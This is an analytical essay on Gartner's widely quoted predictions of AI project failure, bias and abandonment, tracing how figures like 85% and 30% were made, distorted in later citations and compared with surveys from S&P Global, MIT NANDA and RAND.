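# Gartner's predictions of AI project failure, bias and abandonment

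## How Gartner makes and publishes its predictions

Gartner, Inc., based in Stamford, Connecticut, sells research and advice, mostly about technology, to businesses and governments. Its analysts also publish predictions, and three about artificial intelligence projects going wrong are now often quoted in business writing. In 2018 Gartner predicted that 85% of AI projects would deliver "erroneous outcomes" due to bias through 2022. In 2024 it predicted that organisations would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after proof of concept by the end of 2025, and in 2025 that they would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027.

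Generative AI produces text, images, code or other content. Agentic AI means systems that pursue a goal over several steps and take actions with little human direction. A proof of concept is a small trial that tests whether an idea can work, before anyone builds it for real use. A pilot comes next and is a limited trial with real users or real data. A system is in production once an organisation uses it regularly in its work. Abandonment means stopping a project before it reaches production.

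### Who pays Gartner

Gartner took in $6.5 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. About $5.1 billion of that came from its Insights segment, which sells subscriptions to research and access to the analysts who write it. Conferences brought in $645 million and consulting $552 million. About 13,300 organisations subscribe. The slides for Gartner's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results* (2026) give an average contract value of about $388,000 per client organisation.

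Most of Gartner's customers are executives who buy and use technology, such as chief information officers and heads of finance, but technology vendors are customers too. On an earnings call, Gartner (2023) estimated that these executives make up 95% of its potential market and vendors the other 5%. These are shares of the market it could sell to, not of its revenue.

Analysts also get information from these relationships. Gartner counts more than 510,000 client interactions a year and more than 23,000 briefings in which vendors describe their products. This probably gives its analysts more contact with real projects than any academic survey could. But the interactions aren't a random sample of projects, because clients choose when to call, and those whose projects are in trouble have more reason to.

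### From client report to headline

A Gartner prediction usually starts in a report for subscribers. The press office then issues a release with one percentage near the top, which journalists repeat and vendors use in their marketing. The public mostly sees the percentage in the release, the news coverage or the marketing, not in the report.

It is much harder to find out how Gartner chooses the percentage in a prediction. In a set of answers about its independence, Gartner says that teams covering a topic develop positions together, and that other analysts and management must review each document before publication to catch inconsistencies in method, data collection and conclusions. But it doesn't explain there how a team settles on 60% rather than 50% or 70%, or mention anyone scoring a prediction once its date has passed. In research for clients, Gartner has called its predictions "strategic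 planning assumptions", a name that fits a planning aid better than a measurement.

Renee Murphy, an analyst at the rival firm Forrester, told Tech Monitor that Forrester reviews the accuracy of its previous year's predictions every year. She also said that when you make a prediction as an analyst, you are "pretty much left alone to your own devices". That sounds less formal than the process Gartner describes.

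Gartner's *Content Compliance Policy*, which sets the rules for outsiders who want to quote the company, includes a disclaimer that its publications "consist of the opinions" of its research organisation and that readers should not take them as statements of fact. Vendors must print the disclaimer when they advertise their inclusion in a report. The 2015 press release discussed in the next part has no such disclaimer.

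The courts have treated at least some of this research as opinion too. NetScout Systems, a vendor that Gartner had ranked below some of its competitors, sued for defamation and alleged a "pay to play" scheme. The Connecticut Supreme Court upheld judgment for Gartner because everything Gartner had said about NetScout was opinion that could not support either claim, according to the summary on Justia's *Netscout Systems, Inc. v. Gartner, Inc* page. Gartner (2020) announced that the case had "affirmed the independence and objectivity" of its research. That seems to me more than the summary supports, because a ruling that a statement is opinion does not settle how good or independent the opinion is.

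The same policy also affects how long a prediction can be quoted. Outsiders must quote Gartner's research word for word, because paraphrase could change the meaning, and Gartner generally wants quotations to come from research less than twelve months old. The rules seem looser for press releases, which marketers may use for as long as the releases stay on Gartner's website, provided the date is included. So marketers can apparently keep using the short public version of a prediction after the report behind it has become too old to quote.

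### The parts of a prediction

Gartner's AI predictions follow a form it was already using for big data projects, which collect and analyse data too large or too varied for conventional databases. In September 2015, Gartner predicted that, through 2017, 60% of these projects would "fail to go beyond piloting and experimentation, and will be abandoned" (Gartner, 2015). The prediction specifies a group of projects, an event that happens to some of them, a threshold and a deadline. Gartner also listed causes, mostly a failure to change mindsets and culture.

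Gartner did not specify whether its prediction covered only its own clients' projects or all projects, or whether a two-week experiment counts the same as a platform costing millions. Small experiments are numerous and easy to drop, so including them raises the failure rate. The prediction also combines failure to move beyond piloting with abandonment, although a project can stay in pilot for three years without being abandoned.

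The abandonment rate at a prediction's deadline can reasonably be calculated in two ways, because some projects may still be undecided. Suppose that companies start 100 projects, and that by the deadline they have stopped 30, put 30 into production and left 40 running as trials. The abandonment rate is 30% of all projects, or 50% of those whose outcome is known. A prediction that at least 40% would be abandoned is true only under the second method.

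The claims about causes are separate from the predicted failure rate. Even if 60% of projects ended after the pilot, that would not show that culture was the cause.

Gartner's two most recent AI predictions are also hard to interpret because each gives only a lower bound, "at least 30%" in one and "over 40%" in the other. The "at least 30%" prediction would be equally correct if organisations abandoned 31% of projects or 90%. An analyst who expects 35% and one who expects 80% could both make that prediction, and Gartner gives no probability that would help readers tell which of these it expects. People who repeat the figure tend to drop "at least", which turns the lower bound into an estimate of 30% that Gartner never gave.

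The usefulness of a prediction that gives only a minimum also depends on what readers already expected. Companies run trials partly to weed out weak ideas, so a company that drops none of them may be testing too little. If companies ordinarily drop half of what they try, a prediction that they will drop at least 30% is hardly a warning.

The abandonment rate also depends on whether one counts projects or firms. If ten firms run ten projects each and every firm stops three, thirty of the hundred projects have stopped, so the project-level rate is 30%. The firm-level rate, meaning here the share of firms that stopped at least one project, is 100%. If instead three of the firms stop all ten of their projects and the other seven stop none, both rates are 30%.

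A survey might instead measure the share of firms that stopped *most* of their projects. That share would be 0% in the first case and 30% in the second. The same project-level rate can therefore produce firm-level figures anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on how the stopped projects are spread across firms and how the question is worded. Gartner's predictions are about projects, but survey questions are often about firms, since a manager can more easily say whether the company has dropped a project than what share of its projects it has dropped. Anyone comparing a survey result with a Gartner prediction first has to check whether the survey result is for projects or firms.

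### How 60% became 85%

Gartner published its 2015 prediction in a press release that was chiefly about getting started with advanced analytics. The 60% figure appeared once, in the first paragraph, with no survey, count of projects or description of method. Four pieces of advice followed, from picking a business problem that offered an early win to deciding whether to build skills in-house. The release directed readers who wanted more to a client report, *How to Take a First Step to Advanced Analytics*, and to a Gartner summit in Munich the next month, where research director Lisa Kart was due to speak.

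In November 2017, a few weeks before the forecast period ended, the Gartner analyst Nick Heudecker wrote on Twitter that the company had been "too conservative" and that the failure rate was "closer to 85 percent". The technology columnist Asay (2017) reported the remark in *85% of big data projects fail* and spoke to Heudecker, who blamed the difficulty of fitting new systems into existing processes, along with management resistance, internal politics, missing skills, and security and governance problems. The only basis Asay gives for the number is that Heudecker had worked through a great many botched projects. That experience may well help explain why projects fail, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many do, because someone whose job is to look at botched projects sees few of the others.

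Asay also cites a survey by the consultancy NewVantage Partners in which 80% of executives called their big data projects successful. He trusts the more pessimistic figure because he thinks the teams doing the work know better than their bosses. That may be true, but he gives no figures from the teams either.

The 85% figure may not be a revision of the 60% figure. Gartner's 2015 prediction was about projects abandoned after the trial stage. Heudecker was talking about failure, and a system can reach production and still disappoint the company that paid for it. If companies had abandoned 60% of projects and been disappointed by another 25%, both figures would be right. And if Gartner had written "at least 60%" in 2015, a result of 85% would have confirmed the prediction.

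Others stated the numbers with more certainty as they repeated them. Asay described the 60% as an estimate of how many projects fail, though it had been a forecast of how many companies would abandon them, and by the end of his column he was calling the remainder from the 85% figure "the current 15% success rate". Axryd, who ran a data science company, reported in *Why 85% of Big Data projects fail* (2019) that the tweet had been deleted by April 2019, but still used its number in the headline. Later that year, Max Henrion's *Why most big data analytics projects fail* (2019), written for the operations research society INFORMS, called 85% the "actual failure rate based on interviews with analysts in large organizations". It cites Asay's column for this, but the column mentions no such interviews.

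The figure was still in use in 2026, when Gahi wrote in *What Went Wrong with Data Lakes* that Gartner had put the failure rate of big data projects at 60% to 85%. This range combines a forecast with an analyst's remark from two years later. Gahi is more careful than most, listing the figure as an analyst estimate with an undisclosed methodology and warning that published failure rates can't be compared because they define failure differently. But he takes the upward revision as a sign of an "initial undercount", although none of these accounts indicates that anyone counted. Gartner's current policy bars outsiders from quoting its analysts' informal comments, which would rule out Heudecker's tweet.

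None of the sources in this chain of citations shows whether the 2015 prediction came true. The 85% figure is another Gartner opinion, though it can be mistaken for a measure of the earlier prediction's accuracy.

### Does Gartner profit from pessimism?

Gartner sells advice on avoiding the failures it predicts, so a sceptic will say that the predictions are advertising. Parts of the 2015 release do read that way, as it follows an alarming number with tips, a report and a conference. Gartner has the same commercial interest in AI. In the annual report's letter to shareholders, its chief executive and chief financial officer say that the company helps clients "scale from pilots to enterprise adoption", the stage at which Gartner expects many projects to end. They also call AI a "long-term growth runway" for the business.

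The letter also describes how Gartner uses a neural network to analyse what clients search for and ask about, and how analysts then write research to match those priorities. If clients worry about failed pilots, Gartner will produce research on failed pilots, which can skew what it publishes even if its analysts are honest.

Gartner's *Independence and Objectivity* argues that the company has "no vested interest" in whether a particular technology succeeds because it neither sells nor implements technology. Its analysts may not own stock in the companies or sectors they cover, most of its revenue comes from users of technology, and an internal ombuds office looks into complaints. These are decent safeguards against favouring one vendor over another, but they don't fully answer the objection, since a firm can be neutral about which product wins and still gain when buyers feel they need guidance.

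I think the way Gartner earns its money gives it reasons not to exaggerate AI failure. More than three quarters of its Insights contracts run for several years, and it kept about 85% of its client organisations in the year to the end of 2025. Because it relies on renewals, false alarms could hurt its business. Vendors also buy its services and exhibition space, and they would presumably like to hear that AI projects work. The clients who pay best are probably those who believe that AI can succeed but doubt that their company can manage it alone, so Gartner has to give them hope as well as warnings.

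This reply is limited because clients renew when they find the whole service useful, and they can do that without checking whether the 60% prediction was right. The commercial objection is therefore a reason to ask for the evidence behind each number, but it can't show that any of the numbers is wrong. A published record of past predictions and their results would answer the objection better than any code of conduct.

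*The business of expectations* (2010), by Neil Pollock and Robin Williams of the University of Edinburgh, describes industry analysts as "promissory organizations", firms that sell expectations about technology and thereby help to shape it. For a later book, *How Industry Analysts Shape the Digital Future*, they drew on interviews and observation at Gartner and other firms to examine how analysts create their predictions and how customers judge and use them. A reviewer for LSE, who had worked on IT projects as a senior manager at Lancaster University, recalled mistaking "Gartner" for a colleague for a while because people kept citing the name in meetings.

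If these scholars are right about that influence, a prediction of abandonment is harder to check than a weather forecast, because the people it describes can read it and change what they do. A chief information officer who reads that most projects are abandoned after the pilot may cancel a doubtful one sooner. Another may spend money on training and save a project that would otherwise have been abandoned.

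## The 2018 prediction that 85% of AI projects would give erroneous outcomes

Gartner made the earliest of its three AI predictions on 13 February 2018, in a press release mainly about how few companies used AI. It predicted that "through 2022, 85 percent of AI projects will deliver erroneous outcomes" because of "bias in data, algorithms or the teams responsible for managing them" (Gartner, 2018). The release contains no survey result, count of projects or method behind the 85%.

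Gartner offered four lessons from early AI projects, and the prediction comes under the third, on companies' lack of in-house skills. Gartner had concluded from conversations with clients that most organisations were poorly prepared for AI and planned to rely heavily on outside providers. In its survey of chief information officers, 53% of organisations rated their ability to mine and exploit data as "limited", the lowest level. Straight after the prediction, the analyst Jim Hare advised companies to store more data and to make sure that outside experts passed their knowledge on to employees, but he did not mention finding or correcting bias there.

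The figures at the top of the release came from the same survey, in which 4% of chief information officers had implemented AI and another 46% planned to. Elliot (2019), in *Key Trends in Applying Real-World AI*, a set of Gartner slides, shows that the survey question asked 3,138 respondents about their organisation's plans for various digital technologies. The answers can't show whether anyone's project gave biased results, so the 85% can't have come from them. Only about 125 of the respondents had deployed AI, so even a question about bias would have covered few working systems. A year later, after Gartner had reworded the question, the share that had deployed AI was 14%. Most of the projects that the prediction covered had probably not started when Gartner made it.

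Gartner may have explained the 85% in *Lessons From Early AI Projects*, the client report to which the release directs subscribers.

### What Gartner meant by bias

Gartner's sentence makes sense with either the everyday or the statistical meaning of "bias". In everyday use, bias means treating some people unfairly, while in statistics it means error that is consistently in one direction, whether or not it harms anyone.

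*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) collects cases of deployed AI systems that did not work. Three of these cases fit the three sources of bias that Gartner named.

The first case involves bad data. In 2011 Idaho set out to build a formula to limit Medicaid assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. Some people's allowances fell drastically, and the state called the formula a trade secret until a court ordered it to disclose the details. The builders had thrown out two-thirds of their historical records because of data entry errors and entries that made no sense, and had based the formula on the rest.

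An algorithm can also be biased even when the records are accurate, if its designers choose the wrong thing for it to predict or care too little about one kind of error. Raji and colleagues mention a tool for allocating hospital resources that put healthy patients ahead of sick ones. Its misjudgements mostly affected Black and lower-income patients.

The British Home Office is a good example of bias in the team. After a BBC investigation into cheating on English language tests, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for people who had sat the test for someone else. ETS classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office lacked the expertise to check these results, and it began cancelling visas without first getting an expert opinion. Experts later disputed the error rate, with estimates from 1% to 30%. Raji and colleagues criticise how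 much more effort went into finding cheats than into protecting people who had not cheated.

These sources overlap. Raji and colleagues class the Idaho case as a failure of implementation because a team decided to use the records even though they were poor. Their account gives no indication that the formula favoured one group over another, so the case is an example of bias only in the broader, statistical sense.

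Gartner seems to have had this broader sense in mind. In a February 2019 release on common misconceptions about AI, Gartner (2019) described bias-free AI as a myth and called AI "intrinsically biased in one way or the other". The analyst Alexander Linden recommended diverse data, diverse teams and having team members review each other's work to reduce selection bias, which comes from unrepresentative data, and confirmation bias, which is favouring evidence for what one already believes. That June, in another release quoting Hare, Gartner (2019) distinguished bias based on race, gender, age or location from bias based on the structure of the data. Both releases came out a year or more after the prediction, so they help interpret it but do not establish exactly what Gartner meant at the time.

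If Gartner did mean bias this broadly, the 85% figure is harder to understand. Every AI system would be biased, including those in the 15% of projects that avoid erroneous outcomes. The two groups would then have to differ in how much error they produce, and Gartner did not specify an amount.

### Counting the same projects three ways

Suppose an auditor examines 20 AI projects, all in use, and can tell which of their errors come from bias. The figures in this table are invented.

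| What counts as an erroneous outcome due to bias | Projects out of 20 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| At least one biased output | 17 | 85% |
| Biased errors in more than 1% of decisions | 6 | 30% |
| The organisation stops the project because of bias | 1 | 5% |

The projects are the same in each row, and Gartner's sentence is consistent with all three counts, though the last requires a strained reading.

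The first count also depends on how much people use a system. If a system makes a biased error in 1 of every 10,000 decisions on average, and each error is independent of the others, the chance of at least one such error in *n* decisions is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. This is about 10% after 1,000 decisions, 63% after 10,000 and over 99% after 50,000. On this reading, almost any heavily used system would eventually count towards the 85%, even if its errors were rare, and the prediction would be almost certain to come true.

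A 1% limit avoids this problem, but the right limit depends on what the system does. One biased error in 200 might be tolerable in film recommendations but not in decisions to cancel visas. It is also unclear whether a project still counts if its team finds the bias in the first month and fixes it.

### How it became "85% of AI projects fail"

By the end of 2018 the prediction was already circulating as one about failure. In *Why does Gartner predict up to 85% of AI projects*, a post on the blog of the software company BMC, Kidd wrote that 85% of AI projects "won't deliver for CIOs". She attributed the failures to the risk of replacing old systems, confusion about AI, unsuitable data and a shortage of skilled people, and did not mention bias. Her references are two news articles, from ZDNet and InformationWeek, so the change in meaning may have started before her post. It could have been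 a simple slip, since "deliver erroneous outcomes" is close in wording to "don't deliver". Her headline also presents the figure as a maximum, "up to 85%".

Once the claim was about failure, others could subtract the failure rate from 100% to get a success rate. *The AI Data Scientist* (2025) lists a 2021 VentureBeat article in its references, with a note that the article cites a Gartner estimate that only 15% of AI deployments succeed. Asay had done the same subtraction with the big data figure.

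Academic papers then repeated the claim. McGregor and Hostetler (2023), in *Data-Centric Governance*, repeated an estimate that up to 85% of AI projects "fail to deliver or fall short". They credit a different Gartner report, from November 2018, so there may be a second source for the number, although their wording is closer to Kidd's than to the February release. Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Making the Right Thing*, a peer-reviewed conference paper, stated as a current fact that "about 85% of AI initiatives fail", citing Kidd's post and three other works. They attribute the failures to costs that exceed the benefits, models that perform too poorly, products that users don't need, and ethical problems such as biased data. The paper thus keeps Gartner's percentage but makes bias part of one reason among four, whereas Gartner's prediction attributed the whole 85% to bias.

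Vendors also cite the 85% figure. Miramant, chief executive of Blue Orange Digital, attributes to Gartner the claim that 85% of enterprise AI projects "fail to deliver business value" in *Why 85% of AI Projects Fail (And What Data Teams Get Wrong)*. He complains that people who cite the figure never give the real reason, which he says is data, though data was the first cause on Gartner's list.

Some writers may have confused the AI prediction with Heudecker's figure of 85% for the failure of big data projects. This is plausible because the two figures are identical and Gartner issued them three months apart, but there is no proof. Kidd, at least, seems to have started from the AI prediction, because she also repeats the 4% and 46% from the February release. Gartner published a similar figure that October, when it predicted that 80% of AI projects would remain "alchemy", a forecast covered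 in TDWI's *Gartner Reveals Top Strategic Predictions* (2018).

A few writers have tried to correct the claim. Packt's *Avoiding AI failure* says it is probably a misreading of the 2018 sentence, but adds that it is hard to be certain of the original source. In Packt's *Why AI projects fail*, an interviewee who works for a drug company objects that a model can stay out of production without the project being a failure, and compares AI projects with vaccines, of which over 80% fail. A post on ProjectManagement.com, *Why do AI Projects Fail?* (2025), restores both the "erroneous outcomes" and the 2022 deadline. However, it lists the causes as bias in the data, "misaligned algorithms" and the project team's implementation, whereas Gartner had blamed bias in the data, the algorithms and the team.

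### Whether anyone can score it

To check the prediction, someone would have to take a fair sample of the AI projects that ran from 2018 to 2022, define an erroneous outcome and test each system for it. The available evidence covers only parts of this.

Audits test whether AI systems give erroneous outcomes. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California used Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition product, to compare members of the US Congress with a database of mugshots. Raji and colleagues recount that it falsely matched 28 members, and that people of colour made up a disproportionate share of the errors. Amazon replied that police should set the product to report only matches with at least 95% or 99% confidence. The ACLU had used the default setting, which was lower, and Amazon had promoted the product to police with thresholds of 80% or 85%. So even for a single product,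 the number of erroneous outcomes depends on the confidence threshold. Auditors also tend to choose systems they already have reason to suspect, so averaging their results would exaggerate how common bias is.

Collections of incidents cover many more systems, but only those that attracted attention. Raji and colleagues started from a public repository, the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC), which then had over 800 cases. They kept 283 in which the technology itself had failed and caused harm. That is about 35% of the reported controversies, not of all AI projects, because the repository would not include projects that worked well or whose errors nobody noticed. They wanted to classify kinds of failure, which didn't require a representative sample.

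Chappidi and Singh's *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) shows how much this selection matters. By October 2025 the same repository had 2,109 entries, and they found 91 in which an organisation had abandoned an AI system. Ethical concerns contributed in 81 of those cases, and 41 of them involved bias or discrimination. They also surveyed practitioners, who described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned and 5 that they thought should have been. Ethical concerns contributed in only 3 of these 17 cases, while 14 involved development problems such as poor data or weak performance.

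The rate is 89% in one source and 18% in the other. Most of the repository's cases ended after the system was in use, when journalists and campaigners could see it, whereas many of the survey's cases ended earlier and in private. The survey had only 28 eligible respondents, who answered open calls, and is too small to generalise from, but it suggests that public incidents overstate how often ethical problems end a project. Neither source counts systems that gave biased results but stayed in use, which may be the largest group.

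Larger surveys of firms have mostly covered other topics. Gartner (2025) asked 360 IT leaders about introducing generative AI tools, and only 23% were very confident that their organisation could manage security and governance. This measures confidence, and a manager who lacks it may still have a fair system. Gartner (2026) measured failure among AI projects in IT infrastructure and operations and put the rate at 20%, although 57% of the leaders reported at least one failure. It attributed the failures mainly to excessive ambition and poor scoping.

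Many firms probably couldn't answer a question about biased outcomes even if asked. Gartner (2026) predicts that 40% of organisations deploying AI will have dedicated tools for monitoring its performance, bias and outputs by 2028. If that is roughly right, most organisations did not have such tools between 2018 and 2022. They could have checked for bias in other ways, but managers who never checked couldn't report how often it occurred.

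Gartner's later publications do little to show whether the prediction came true. Neither of its 2019 releases on bias mentions the 85% figure again, and Elliot lists "biases, bad data" as one of eight kinds of risk in AI projects without saying how common it is. In August 2022, a few months before the deadline, Gartner (2022) reported that 54% of AI projects made it from pilot to production. That figure is hard to reconcile with the popular claim if "fail" means never getting past the pilot. It neither supports nor undermines the original prediction, because a system in production can still be biased.

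### The prediction as a warning

The best defence of the prediction is that Gartner meant it as a warning. In 2018 many companies were about to buy AI they didn't understand, from suppliers they couldn't check, and train it on data they admitted they handled badly. Telling them to build their own skills was good advice. The Idaho formula and the Home Office's visa cancellations show what can happen when an organisation can't judge its data or its supplier's results.

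The concern about data has also lasted. Gartner's *Lack of AI-Ready Data Puts AI Projects at Risk* (2025) cites a July 2024 survey of 1,203 data management leaders, which found that 63% of organisations either lacked the right data management practices for AI or were unsure whether they had them.

The 2018 passage is rather thin as a warning about bias, though. A company that followed Hare's advice to store more data could end up with more of the same biased data. A year later, Linden gave the more useful advice to diversify the data and have colleagues review each other's work. The advice to build skills would have been just as sensible if Gartner had expected 40% of projects to go wrong, so the fact that it was good advice doesn't support the 85% figure.

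## The 2024 prediction that 30% of generative AI projects would be abandoned

On 29 July 2024, at a conference in Sydney, Gartner predicted that organisations would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after proof of concept by the end of 2025. It expected the causes to be poor data quality, inadequate risk controls, escalating costs and unclear business value. Gartner's press release included no data or method behind the 30%, and its headline left out "at least" (Gartner, 2024).

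This prediction is easier to check than the one from 2018, because people can usually remember whether their company stopped a project, whereas "erroneous outcome" could mean almost anything.

Rita Sallam, a Gartner analyst, said at the conference that executives were impatient for returns after the previous year's hype and that organisations were struggling to prove that they had any. Gartner put the cost of using generative AI to transform a business at $5 million to $20 million, depending on the approach. A company that only buys its staff a writing assistant would presumably pay much less.

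The release also cites a Gartner survey of 822 business leaders, conducted between September and November 2023. On average, they reported revenue increases of 15.8%, cost savings of 15.2% and productivity improvements of 22.6%. This doesn't contradict the prediction, since a company can profit from one project after dropping three others. But the figures are the leaders' own estimates, from about a year after ChatGPT came out, and Gartner doesn't specify whether the revenue figure applies to whole companies or only to the parts that used AI. None of these results concerns abandoned projects, so they can't be the source of the 30%.

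### How a successful trial can lead nowhere

A proof of concept usually has few users, a small dataset and a team that watches it closely. Gartner's *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail*, a web page published after the prediction, describes what goes wrong when organisations try to move beyond this stage.

The first problem is data. In a trial, the team can choose and clean the documents by hand. In production, the system may have to search everything the company holds, including outdated and contradictory files, which makes its answers unreliable. Sometimes the company never collected the right data. ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure* reports an example from RAND, an American research institute. An online shop recorded which links its customers clicked but not what else was on the screen, so nobody could work out from the records what the customers had passed over.

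Weak risk controls may not matter while a dozen employees test a system on harmless questions, but they do once it handles personal data or advises customers, and the company's lawyers or board may then refuse to approve it. *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025), a report from the financial data and research company S&P Global, quotes a manager at a large consumer business who pays for more checks before switching on generative AI than for almost any earlier technology, out of worry that it could expose confidential data.

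A trial can also show that a system works without showing that it is worth having. In another of RAND's examples, managers ask for an algorithm to set a product's price. The data scientists build one that finds the price that will sell the most items, but the managers wanted the price with the highest profit margin. Gartner pointed out in 2024 that even when a tool saves time, companies find it hard to turn that into financial gain.

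Costs are the easiest cause to put into numbers. In an example with invented figures, a company tests an assistant that answers questions from staff, then offers it to everyone. It pays $5 per million tokens, the fragments of text that providers charge for.

| | Trial | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 50 | 20,000 |
| Requests per user per month | 200 | 400 |
| Tokens per request | 2,000 | 10,000 |
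| Cost per request | $0.01 | $0.05 |
| Cost per month | $100 | $400,000 |

The number of users has grown 400-fold but the cost has grown 4,000-fold, because people find more uses for the assistant and it now reads company documents before it answers. The annual cost is $4.8 million, excluding security and support.

That is $20 per employee per month. If the assistant saves each employee one hour a month, and an hour costs the company $40, the time saved is in theory worth twice the price. But the company gains only if employees use that hour productively, which a trial with 50 keen volunteers can't establish. Rising costs and unclear value are therefore often the same problem, because the company can't judge whether the price is too high without knowing what the assistant is worth.

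The design of the system also affects the bill. If the company could send three quarters of the requests to a smaller model at a tenth of the price, the monthly bill would fall to $130,000. Gartner recommends this kind of routing. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) reports in *高德納報告示警* that Gartner now also predicts that at least half of generative AI projects will exceed their budgets by 2028 because of poor design choices and a lack of operating expertise. Many companies will pay the extra cost rather than abandon their projects.

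Gartner's four causes leave out the people meant to use the system. Its later page adds a fifth, poor change management, where employees don't take up a tool even when it works. In *The GenAI Divide*, Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) describe a corporate lawyer whose firm had spent $50,000 on contract-analysis software, but who kept using ChatGPT for drafting because she found its output better. When the researchers asked executives and users what stops pilots from growing, unwillingness to adopt new tools ranked first. In S&P Global's survey, 28% of organisations named staff resistance as a challenge and 29% named budgets.

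### The outcome Gartner reported

Gartner later reported, on an undated page, that organisations had abandoned at least 50% of generative AI projects after proof of concept by the end of "last year". A Computer Weekly article with the same title, *Why 50% of GenAI projects fail*, gives the date as "by the end of 2025", so Gartner's page appears to date from 2026 and to cover the whole period of the prediction.

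By Gartner's figure of "at least 50%", the prediction came true by a wide margin, but there is little reason to trust the figure. Gartner doesn't describe its sample or say how it classified projects that were still running as trials at the deadline. It mentions analysing "hundreds of GenAI implementations" to identify the causes, but doesn't explain how it chose them or whether the 50% comes from them. "At least 50%" is also an odd way to report a measurement, since anyone who had counted would have an exact figure. The sentence also repeats the four causes from 2024 in the same words and order, although the page goes on to describe the fifth, so it reads more like the old forecast with a new number than a survey result.

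The 30% threshold was also low. Gartner's surveys from 2019 and 2021 found that an average of 53% and 54% of AI projects, respectively, made it into production, so nearly half did not, even before generative AI became popular. Some of those may still have been in pilot rather than abandoned, but someone who had read the 2021 result could have predicted "at least 30%" without knowing anything about generative AI.

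### Gartner's other success rates

Gartner has published several other figures that people could mistake for a test of the prediction. Its releases describe what it measured but do not quote the survey questions.

| Survey | Respondents | What Gartner measured | Result | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, October–December 2021 | 699, at organisations in the US, Germany and the UK that had deployed AI or intended to within three years | AI projects that go from pilot to production | 54% on average | Project |
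| Gartner, November–December 2025 | 782 leaders of IT infrastructure and operations | AI uses that fully succeed and meet expected returns; uses that fail outright | 28%; 20% | Project |
| Gartner, January–April 2026 | 1,303, at organisations with revenue of at least $50 million | Organisations that have successfully scaled AI across several business units or become "AI-first" | 22% | Firm |

Gartner (2026) reported the last of these in September. One company could fit all three results in the column, so the difference between 54% and 22% isn't necessarily a decline. Suppose its infrastructure department pilots ten AI systems, puts five into production and gets the expected returns from three. Half its projects reached production and 30% fully succeeded, but the company doesn't count towards the 22% because it uses AI in only one department.

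The 28% and the 20% leave 52% of uses that were neither full successes nor outright failures. Whether AI in infrastructure mostly succeeds or mostly fails depends on how one counts them.

In the 2021 survey, a third of organisations were applying AI across several business units, compared with 22% in 2026. AI use probably hasn't fallen, because the later figure counts only successful scaling and the two samples differ. An even stricter test gives a lower figure, with only 3% of organisations saying they have met their goals for productivity and savings from AI, according to *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity* (Moore, 2026).

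### Evidence from outside Gartner

S&P Global's survey comes closest to testing the prediction. In October and November 2024, the company surveyed 1,006 people, mostly mid-level and senior staff in North America and Europe. It asked them what percentage of their organisation's AI projects in proof of concept "are abandoned before production", which is nearly Gartner's own wording. The average answer was 46%. If their estimates are roughly right, abandonment had passed 30% a year before Gartner's deadline.

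However, the 46% figure covers all AI, not just generative AI. It is also the average of the organisations' own rates, which can be far from the share of all projects that were stopped. If one company stops 8 of its 10 projects and another stops 9 of its 90, their rates are 80% and 10%, which average 45%. Together, though, they have stopped only 17% of their projects.

Journalists have mostly quoted another result from the same question, that the share of companies abandoning *most* of their AI projects rose from 17% to 42% in a year. This can't be compared with Gartner's 30%, which is a share of projects, not companies. Lazzaro (2025), in *‘AI fatigue’ is settling in as companies’ proofs of concept increasingly fail*, dated the rise from 2024 to "so far this year" (2025). S&P Global had collected the answers in late 2023 and late 2024, but the mistake is understandable because it labels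 the surveys 2024 and 2025. Hale (2026), in *'Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data'*, reported in November that over half of firms had abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals. That is also a share of companies, and it is weaker evidence of abandonment if it includes companies that dropped only one project in fifty.

The best-known figure is that 95% of generative AI pilots fail. It comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's NANDA project. Challapally and colleagues interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences and reviewed over 300 publicly known AI projects. They found that 60% of organisations had looked into AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully implemented one. An implementation counted as successful only if users or executives had noticed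 a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit.

These are all firm-level rates, and 95% is the share of organisations without such a success, including the 80% that never ran a pilot. The podcast host Robert Wiblin made this criticism in an episode recorded in February 2026. Of the organisations that ran a pilot, a quarter succeeded. Challapally and colleagues are partly to blame for the confusion, because they call the result a "95% failure rate for enterprise AI solutions". For general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, they report that 50% of organisations had run a pilot and 40% had implemented one.

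Wiblin also points out that the sample is tiny. If the 5% comes from the 52 interviews, as he supposes, it represents two or three organisations. If it was three, even a perfectly random sample would be compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 16%. He adds that everyone behind the report was working on AI agents, the technology it recommends as the solution.

However, he overcorrects slightly. He concludes that "a quarter of custom applications of AI rapidly turn a profit", but the figure is a quarter of organisations, and a productivity gain was enough to qualify. The rate for applications could be lower or higher. The report also does not measure abandonment, since a pilot without a marked effect may still be running.

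RAND's study is also often cited for a failure rate, usually 80%. RAND took that number from earlier research, which put the rate at up to 80%, twice that of other technology projects. RAND itself interviewed 65 experts about why AI projects fail, a method that can identify causes but can't measure how many projects fail. The experts described misunderstood problems, inadequate data, a preference for the latest technology, weak infrastructure and tasks too hard for AI.

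RAND's interviews also can't show how much each cause matters, though some writers have used them that way. *Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase* (McClure and Gerdau, 2026) first reports that 84% of RAND's interviewees from industry named leadership as the primary cause of failure, but later implies that leadership caused 84% of failures. Even the first figure may overstate leadership's role, because the interviewees were data scientists and engineers, who see their managers' mistakes more clearly than their own. The article also lists RAND's 80% next to S&P Global's 42%, although RAND's figure is about projects and S&P Global's is about firms.

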